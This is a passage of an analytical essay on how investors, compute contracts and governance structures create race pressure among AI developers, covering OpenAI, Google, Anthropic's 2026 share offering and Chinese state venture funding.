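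In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI says its cap on investors' returns removes the incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic. This is right for returns above the cap, which AGI might conceivably bring. Below the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar as they would in an ordinary company, so it did not reduce the everyday pressure to earn revenue. OpenAI abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

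Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its main supplier of compute. OpenAI's founders had been wary of Microsoft. In 2016 it had offered them $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would evaluate and promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. In 2018 Karpathy warned that building a product would take attention from research and that investors might push in the wrong directions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2019 announcement that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but said this would change its focus, so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. Eleven months later it opened a paid service through which other companies could use its language models.

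Some steps in this sequence were more forced than others. Altman and Musk could have lobbied for regulation or tried to influence DeepMind from within, so founding a second lab was a choice. Once they wanted to match Google, they needed compute and had little choice but to seek investors. OpenAI had more freedom over products because it had told its first investors never to expect a profit. But it expected to need many billions more, and later investors would want revenue.

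### Anthropic repeats the pattern

Distrust then led to a third lab, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They wanted a lab that would give safety more weight as models grew. They made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Like OpenAI, Anthropic believed it had to work with the most capable models to make them safe, so it needed the same compute and the same kind of investor.

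Anthropic held back its first model, Claude, for a time. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says that it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before any public release. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the models others had already released had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay may even have led OpenAI to release its chatbot sooner. Hao and Warzel (2023), in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, report that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were circulating at OpenAI in November 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders decided to release their own within weeks. If so, OpenAI was reacting to an unreleased product, which is close to the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The account rests on interviews with current and former employees, so it is weaker evidence than the emails.

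### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, and Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not opened to the general public. In December, Google executives were still telling staff that a hasty release could damage the company's reputation. *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that same month that management had declared an emergency and reassigned teams to AI products. A chatbot that answers questions directly might take users away from search, where Google earned most of its advertising revenue.

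Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis, partly to pool their compute. The merger made DeepMind responsible for Google's main models, after it had spent years asking for more independence from the company.

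Some evidence suggests that Google shortened its safety review. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) describes an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to fast-track approval by the staff who check products for fairness and ethics. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that the head of the review team overruled colleagues who had judged Bard unready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority, and the head of the team disputed that she had made the decision alone. The presentation is the better evidence because Google wrote it before it had a complaint to answer.

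OpenAI finished training its next model, GPT-4, in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release, even though ChatGPT's success in the meantime gave the company a strong commercial reason to release it sooner.

### Was the pressure commercial?

Google's behaviour in these months fits the commercial explanation well. It changed its plans within weeks of a domestic competitor's launch, before any government had acted, and it risked losing advertising revenue.

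The founding of OpenAI only partly fits the description of commercial pressure. In 2015 Altman and Musk feared a domestic company, and the pressure reached them through the market for researchers, which is a commercial channel. But they were not mainly trying to protect or make money, and they set up the lab as a nonprofit funded by donations. Profit became important after 2017 as a way to pay for compute, but it also became a goal in itself. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in their September letter that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

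China hardly figures in the early rivalry between the labs. *OpenAI Email Archives* contains one exchange about China, from 21 July 2017, when Musk forwarded a newspaper report on Beijing's plan to lead in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "government project", with question marks for the date of the last step. The Chinese plan gave them a further argument for a change they were already preparing. Musk had told Brockman on 13 July that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and an update of 20 July listed designing a for-profit structure among the next tasks.

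China's absence from the released messages is suggestive, but it does not prove that the founders ignored China. The parties to a lawsuit chose what to release, and a long redaction follows Brockman's mention of a government project. Important conversations also took place by phone, and in 2017 Altman warned American officials of a Chinese AGI project. Still, Google and DeepMind come up throughout, in messages about salaries, hardware and fundraising, where the writers had no need to impress officials.

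A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the founders' motives made little difference, because the technology would have started a race without them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next word of a text. When they spent compute efficiently, the loss L fell as a power of the compute C:

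L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The gain is modest, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate in advance what a larger model would achieve, which gave any company with enough money a reason to build one.

The discovery probably did not depend on the researchers who wrote the paper, several of whom went on to found Anthropic, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. The companies were also competing for talent before OpenAI had achieved anything. In early 2016 Brockman listed a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and a Facebook researcher earning $800,000.

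The reply is persuasive that there would have been a race anyway, but much less persuasive about its timing. Google had the design, the chips and a working chatbot in 2022, but held the chatbot back until OpenAI released one. Without OpenAI, some other company would probably have pushed Google to release its chatbot eventually, but perhaps years later, which would have given safety research more time.

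### Who could enforce the promises

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the strongest formal powers. Altman told Musk in 2022 that it could cancel all equity if safety required it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board. The directors had not tried to halt a model, so this was an imperfect test of whether the board could restrain the company, but it showed that employees and a large investor could together defeat the board that formally controlled it.

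When Musk sued OpenAI, he owned a competitor, xAI, which he had founded in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims on the eve of the trial and only two claims went forward, according to Fortune (2026). These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

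The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims had been filed too late. Musk said he would appeal, and on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately. By mid-August 2026 the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Semafor noted that the verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public.

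In the part of the case that continues, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition through exclusive deals for technology and compute, and by limiting the ability of OpenAI's investors to back its rivals. The judge has doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but has asked for fuller arguments. OpenAI has filed counterclaims, and in July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, consider it unclear whether the antitrust claims will get far. If they succeeded, other labs would find it easier to raise money and rent compute, which would probably speed up the race.

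## Investors, compute contracts and Anthropic's 2026 share offering

In 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist asked for up to $12 million to buy graphics processors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed the figure because a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it a week later, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

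### Why Anthropic has to keep growing

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could stop spending, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Customers also want the newest model. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Much of that probably came from customers upgrading from one Claude model to the next, but Anthropic still has to win most of its revenue again about twice a year.

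Cheap models make it harder for Anthropic to keep its prices high. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have moved bulk work to the cheap models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered, so Anthropic can charge high prices only while its models are clearly better. It cut the price of its Opus models by a fifth in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

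Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 that month, although Amodei had recently called on the whole industry to release new capabilities more slowly. Reuters, in a report carried by The Korea Times, interpreted the release as a response to the momentum OpenAI had gained from its GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic declined to comment. The timing, soon after a competitor's launch and shortly before a share sale, is consistent with commercial pressure.

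Because of their compute contracts, labs need growth as well as customers. A supplier takes years to build a data centre, so a lab has to order capacity before it knows how much its customers will use. If it orders too little, it must rent the rest at short notice. Anthropic had $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. If a lab orders too much, it still has to pay for what it ordered. In February Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if growth is fivefold instead of tenfold, or comes a year late, "you go bankrupt" (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

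Anthropic's largest compute contracts run for years. It has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud and at least $110 billion to Amazon's. It has also signed $451 billion of data-centre leases that have yet to start, and once they do, it will owe the rent regardless of its revenue. Anthropic could end up paying less than the total it has committed, because some commitments depend on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion of commitments, including these conditional ones, in the first version of the prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

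One of Anthropic's computing suppliers, Elon Musk's SpaceX, is also a direct competitor because it now includes xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, and each owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion.

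In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such ties should reduce enmity, because Google keeps part of the value if Anthropic overtakes it, and a less hostile follower lets the leader be more careful. The contracts increase Anthropic's enmity, because it owes the same rent whether it leads or trails and so has more to lose by falling behind.

Investors' expectations add to the pressure. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors would pay that much only if they expected the company to grow. In mid-August, before they learned how far growth had slowed, they had talked of a $2 trillion valuation.

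Employees have a similar interest in growth because they hold shares. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the founders up to 365, though other employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of an employee's wealth may therefore depend on how investors rate Anthropic's models in May 2027, which would give that employee a financial reason to avoid late releases even without pressure from managers.

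### What a delay would cost

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results from the amended prospectus, as does Rijo. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
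| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash donation charges. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on money it had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value largely because investors thought the company was worth more, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss.

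Anthropic was not short of money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The IPO raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the separate sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months.

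Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic holds back its next model for a quarter to test it longer. Revenue stays at the third quarter's $16.96 billion instead of growing by another 46.7 per cent. The loss in that quarter is

16.96 × 0.467 ≈ $7.9 billion,

or about 11 per cent of the payments due that year. If growth then resumes at the old rate, Anthropic stays one quarter behind where it would have been. Over four quarters, the total loss equals the last quarter's revenue on the original path minus today's revenue:

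16.96 × (1.467⁴ − 1) ≈ $62 billion.

No company keeps up that rate for long. At 20 per cent growth a quarter, the same delay costs about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $18 billion over the year. A delay therefore costs the fastest-growing lab the most, and that lab may also be the one whose models most need testing. The true cost could be lower, because Anthropic could rent less short-term compute, or higher, because customers who leave for a competitor may not return.

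Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its funds cover more than three times the year's payments, so a quarter without growth would not bankrupt it. But those funds cover only about 25% of its total commitments, and it needs years of growth to pay the rest. Investors, staff and customers could take a quarter without growth as a sign of weak growth later, and that risk puts more pressure on the company than the next payment does.

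### What Anthropic told investors about safety

According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its precautions may slow its progress while less cautious competitors move ahead. This is weak evidence that the precautions have slowed it, because a company selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, and Anthropic spent more than 90 pages on them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This is better evidence, because the company gave up time while competitors were still training.

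Anthropic also warns of the opposite problem, that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the November amendment, it added that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its own safety policy for AI having dramatically accelerated progress.

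In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone. On the day of the listing, though, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe.

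The two positions are compatible if Amodei promised only to hold back a model that Anthropic considers unsafe. A lab can keep that promise and still advance as fast as its own tests allow, though whether it does so depends on who interprets them.

### Who can say no

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer first decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. That is the argument a lab is most likely to make when it fears being overtaken, so this requirement directly addresses race pressure.

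The trust's members are meant to represent Anthropic's mission, and the trust owns no equity. It elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the ordinary shareholder vote however many shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on ordinary matters, including the election of the other directors.

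The founders' share lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition runs out, or if a supermajority of founders gives it up. Even then, shareholders would need 85 per cent of all Class A shares, the kind the public buys, to take the trust's seats. Public shareholders can also do little to enforce the trust's terms, because an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the offer price, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars.

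Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This gives directors a defence if shareholders complain about a costly delay, but it does not specify when they should delay.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that shareholders who want quick returns should not be able to overrule a safety decision. It describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The Business Times, which is otherwise critical, concedes that the founders' control lets Amodei refuse the Pentagon's demands. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calls the design "deviously self-serving" and thinks shareholders should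 pay less because of it. He objects that shareholders have too little power, which someone who fears shareholder pressure might see as an advantage.

Critics concerned about safety worry about the founders and staff instead. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get special voting shares, called Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. They give up personal profit on the pledged shares, which weakens their financial motive to vote for speed. But the charity still receives more if the share price rises, and employees may have kept other shares.

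Doubts about the trust predate the IPO. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its agreement could easily leave it without real power even if nobody intended that. It also cites OpenAI, where the board had formal authority but turned out not to have control when it dismissed Altman. Anthropic's rules would give founders and employees a formal way to win a similar dispute.

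Anthropic is right that an activist shareholder could not force it to release models earlier. But the people who decide whether to release a model are also among those with the most to gain from releasing it, and the critics are right that the trust might be unable to stop them for long if they chose to hurry. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

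A founder whom shareholders cannot remove is free to slow down or to build faster than they would like, so founder control does not by itself favour caution. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61 per cent of the votes while owning about 14 per cent of the company, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. He has used that freedom to spend heavily, and Meta's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations in the third quarter.

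Investors can also press for weaker controls before they buy shares. OpenAI, like Anthropic, combines a public benefit corporation with a body meant to protect its mission, and it has an agreement with state attorneys general governing this arrangement. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Anthropic's successful sale weakens that argument, since investors bought its shares despite having so little say in the company.

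### Whether markets slow the race

Financing became harder in the autumn of 2026. On 14 October shares in CoreWeave, which buys chips and rents them out, fell 15.5 per cent because investors feared it could not borrow enough at a low enough cost. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, cancelled its IPO that month. Borrowing costs rose, partly because of inflation and partly because AI companies needed so much money, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026). SpaceX had already disappointed many buyers after raising $75 billion in June at $135 a share. Its share price climbed above $200, then fell below the offer price in mid-July.

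Anthropic still sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above the range it had first proposed. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. They fell 8.5 per cent the next day, in what *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) calls a "dramatic unraveling of the AI trade". The fall did not reduce the money Anthropic had already raised.

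Higher borrowing costs hurt the companies that build data centres sooner than they hurt the labs. Nscale, a cloud company with a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic, still lacked binding financing for it in November. If Nscale cannot borrow, Anthropic will get less compute than it planned, even if it has plenty of cash. Politics may also reduce the supply of compute. Texas, which is expected to have over a quarter of planned American data-centre capacity by 2030, elected a governor who has promised to halt new construction. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimate that about 13 gigawatts of announced projects are at risk.

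Suppliers may weaken this restraint by financing one another. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has considered guaranteeing Nscale's debt, according to a report that The Business Times cites. Such a guarantee would keep construction going for longer and spread the losses more widely if revenue fell short. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and suppliers would never receive the revenue they were promised. Even companies as large as Google and Meta are seeking new outside funding for data centres.

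A market downturn, or the expectation of one, can also make a lab hurry. Nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021 and only 71 the following year, so a company that expects investors to lose interest has reason to sell shares quickly, and to have an impressive model ready when it does. OpenAI chose to wait, and plans to list in 2027 after seeing how investors treat Anthropic. If the market falls after a lab has signed its contracts, the lab owes the same amount but has fewer ways to raise money, so it needs revenue from customers sooner. A downturn can therefore slow the growth of compute while increasing the pressure to release whatever models the existing compute has produced.

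A slowdown forced by investors has little to do with safety. Investors sell when they doubt a company's profits, so a lab with dangerous models and plenty of cash would slow down less than a careful lab with heavy debts. No government or company can choose when such a slowdown starts, or end it once the safety work is done.

A market correction would also affect the two countries differently. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, American AI depends on private investors who expect large gains, which exposes it to a correction that spreads from one company to the next, while China relies more on state-led finance and narrower investments. Chinese companies are also exposed, since 286 of them list their shares in the United States, but American labs would probably lose more of their funding in a Wall Street crash, and some of their lead.

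## Chinese state funding and the competition among model developers it produced

Chinese technology start-ups used to raise much of their money abroad. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018 to roughly 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with investors and start-up staff in China. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14 per cent of new Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

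Both governments helped drive out foreign investors. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and many firms shrank or split off their Chinese branches before the order took effect in January 2025. American lawmakers also threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges in a dispute over audits, and this threat closed investors' usual route to cashing out. In China, new asset management rules in 2018 cut off the largest source of domestic private money, and the government's later crackdown on technology platforms added to the damage.

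By 2024, Chinese venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money going into venture funds. The state's share rose partly because other investors withdrew, and it would have risen even if the state had invested no more than before. Whatever the cause, founders had few investors to approach other than the state.

### From Beijing to a start-up

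Most of the state's venture money moves through government guidance funds, which draw private and local money into priority sectors. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) find that government venture investment has grown rapidly since 2014, eventually faster than private venture capital, and attribute the shift to a reform of the government budget law.

The national venture fund of 2025 shows how state money reaches companies. The state planning agency and the Ministry of Finance launched it with 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). It invests in three regional funds covering the areas around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the southern coast near Hong Kong. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds, typically run by private managers, and the sub-funds buy stakes in companies. Officials hope the fund will attract a trillion yuan of local and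 private money over its lifetime.

Chinese government funds commonly invest through other funds. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through four layers of ownership and found that 73 per cent of the money went to other funds first. Delegating makes sense because private managers know the industry better than officials do, but officials sometimes keep control. Wang reports that some guidance-fund managers insist on approving every decision or pick the companies themselves.

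*Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* distinguishes between private investors' pursuit of profit, the central government's geopolitical ambitions and local leaders' career interests. The central government may want to keep up with the United States, but a founder deals with a city official who wants a promotion and a fund manager who wants a return.

### How long-term money turns short-term

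Party leaders have called for more "patient capital", meaning investment that continues through economic cycles and the failure of individual projects. Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but the companies that ultimately receive the money often have only three to five years to show a return.

Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results before their next review, so they favour projects that will show progress by then. They also commonly require companies that take their funding to reinvest some capital in the local economy. A start-up might meet this condition by opening an office or factory it would not otherwise have built, instead of funding longer-term research.

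Private fund managers add their own deadlines. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and their managers must repay their own investors. Most therefore insist on a redemption clause, which requires a company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, usually a date for listing its shares. Wang finds the clause in more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. The law firm Zhong Lun, writing in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), puts the figure at over 90 per cent. Both report that about two-thirds of the clauses also make the founder personally liable.

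Suppose that a sub-fund invests 100 million yuan in a start-up on condition that it lists within five years, with interest at 8 per cent a year. (The terms are illustrative.) If the start-up misses the date, the debt is

100 × 1.08⁵ ≈ 147 million yuan.

The start-up has probably spent the original 100 million on staff and chips, so the investor seeks repayment from the founder. Company law also makes it harder to recover the money from the company, which must reduce its capital before it can buy back its own shares. That requires notifying creditors and getting shareholders' approval, according to ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*. Courts are cautious about claims against the company but generally uphold claims against the founder.

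A founder who cannot pay may lose personal assets, face travel restrictions and be put on a national credit blacklist. China has no general personal bankruptcy law to cancel the debt. A Supreme People's Court interpretation, which Zhong Lun describes as unofficial, gives investors six months to use the right once a company misses its target. Supporters think this spares companies years of uncertainty. Critics say it pushes investors to demand money from firms they might otherwise have left alone.

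The Japan Times (2024) reported that investors were using buyback clauses to demand repayment after a near freeze in new share offerings. State-backed investors did the same. Shenzhen Capital Group, which a local government backs, sought lawyers for 41 legal matters from the start of 2023, and 35 of them concerned buybacks, according to Caixin Global's *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (2024). The clauses frighten founders but rarely recover all the money. Courts side with investors in over 82 per cent of buyback disputes, but only 4.62 per cent lead to full repayment, as Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) reports.

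This is a severe form of race pressure. A founder who loses customers to a competitor, and with them the chance to list the company, may lose their home as well as the business. Armstrong and colleagues would call this high enmity. The funding may have had a geopolitical purpose at first, but founders feel the pressure through investors' deadlines.

China's best-known AI developers have partly avoided these terms. Investor demand for DeepSeek was so high that it could set its own. Eastmoney reports that first-round investors other than the national AI fund had to give up their votes, put their money into an entity that Liang Wenfeng holds, and promise to keep their shares for five years unless the company lists sooner. Two other developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have listed their shares, which removes the risk of missing a listing deadline but exposes them to public shareholders. Terms set by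 impatient investors probably put the most pressure on start-ups that are neither well known nor close to a listing.

### How much money, and whose

No published figure isolates Chinese state spending on advanced AI. The sums below, from Wang and China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025), measure different things over different periods.

| Source of money | Amount in yuan | What the figure covers |
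|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, to the end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion | Commitments in all sectors |
| National chip fund, three phases from 2014 | 687 billion | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion | Early-stage companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture fund, 2025 | 100 billion | AI, chips, quantum, biotechnology and other priorities |
| Alibaba, 2025 to 2027 | More than 380 billion | Planned spending on cloud and AI hardware |
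| Technology giants and three telecoms operators, 2025 | 490 billion | Forecast AI investment in one year |

Adding up the state's figures would count some money twice, because part of the AI fund came from the third phase of the chip fund. The 7.7 trillion yuan is money that investors have committed but may not have paid in yet, and it includes infrastructure funds. Without the infrastructure funds, commitments total 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

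"AI" is an equally loose category. Beraja and colleagues find that 23 per cent of government funds' investment went to AI firms. Given their total of $912 billion, that is about $210 billion over roughly a decade. But they identify 1.4 million AI firms in China's company register, few of which can be training advanced models, and private funds put almost the same share of their money, 21 per cent, into such firms. They also cite an estimate that the government invested up to $10 billion in AI research and development in 2018, and caution that precise figures are hard to obtain.

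The line between state and private money is unclear. The forecast of 490 billion yuan, from researchers at Renmin University, combines Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance with three state-controlled telecoms operators. DeepSeek's two funding rounds are also hard to classify. The national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan each time, or just over 1 per cent of the total. Including state-controlled companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life raises the state's share to about 19 per cent. But China Mobile also sells computing services and may have had business reasons to invest.

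Despite these doubts, private companies clearly pay for most of the work on leading models. Alibaba plans to spend nearly 130 billion yuan a year for three years, a total more than six times the size of the entire national AI fund. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that most Chinese developers of large language models rely primarily on private funding. Several local governments give these developers compute vouchers worth 1 million to 10 million yuan a year, which cover 10 to 30 per cent of a typical purchase. The vouchers would matter to a start-up but are very small compared with Alibaba's planned spending.

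State investment can attract private money. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of research by Beraja and colleagues, reports that 71 per cent of AI firms with both government and private investors took government money first. Private investors were also much likelier to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, which suggests that they were responding more to the government's choice of company than to its money. Government-backed companies had produced less software than privately backed ones before the investment, but they increased their output faster afterwards. Officials may have chosen well, though a firm that starts from a low base can grow quickly in percentage terms, and government backing may itself bring in business.

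### The Hundred Model War

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, released its own chatbot in March 2023 in response to ChatGPT. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, roughly 40 per cent of the world's total. The competition among their developers is known in Chinese as *bai mo da zhan*, the Hundred Model War. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance competed with Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan, MiniMax and dozens of smaller companies whose models were nearly identical.

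Wang attributes the competition to state priorities that drew too much capital into one field, but the timing suggests that the market started it. Companies built those 130 models before regulators approved Baidu's chatbot and ten other models for release in August 2023, and well before the national AI fund existed. Private companies also paid for much of the competition. By March 2024, Alibaba alone had invested in the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot and 01.AI while developing its own models. The government had named AI a strategic technology in 2017, which no doubt reassured investors, but the new factor in late 2022 was a competitor's product, ChatGPT.

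Humanoid robots fit Wang's argument better, because the state moved first and the companies followed. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that singled out the robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then wrote their own plans and set up funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Unitree, a robot maker that had attracted little notice for years, raised nearly 1 billion yuan after the guidelines came out. Its investors included Shenzhen Capital Group, the fund that had been suing over buybacks.

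Model developers with near-identical products had little to compete on except price. They cut what they charged other companies for access by more than 90 per cent. Use of models on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as much as in the whole of 2024. That is close to ten times the average monthly rate of 2024. If prices fell by 90 per cent over the same period, tenfold use would bring in

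0.1 × 10 = 1

times the old revenue. Developers would have served ten times as much text for the same income. Their cost per token was falling too, so this need not mean that they lost money on every sale, but it left little to pay for research. Some had to raise money at lower valuations, change their business or close.

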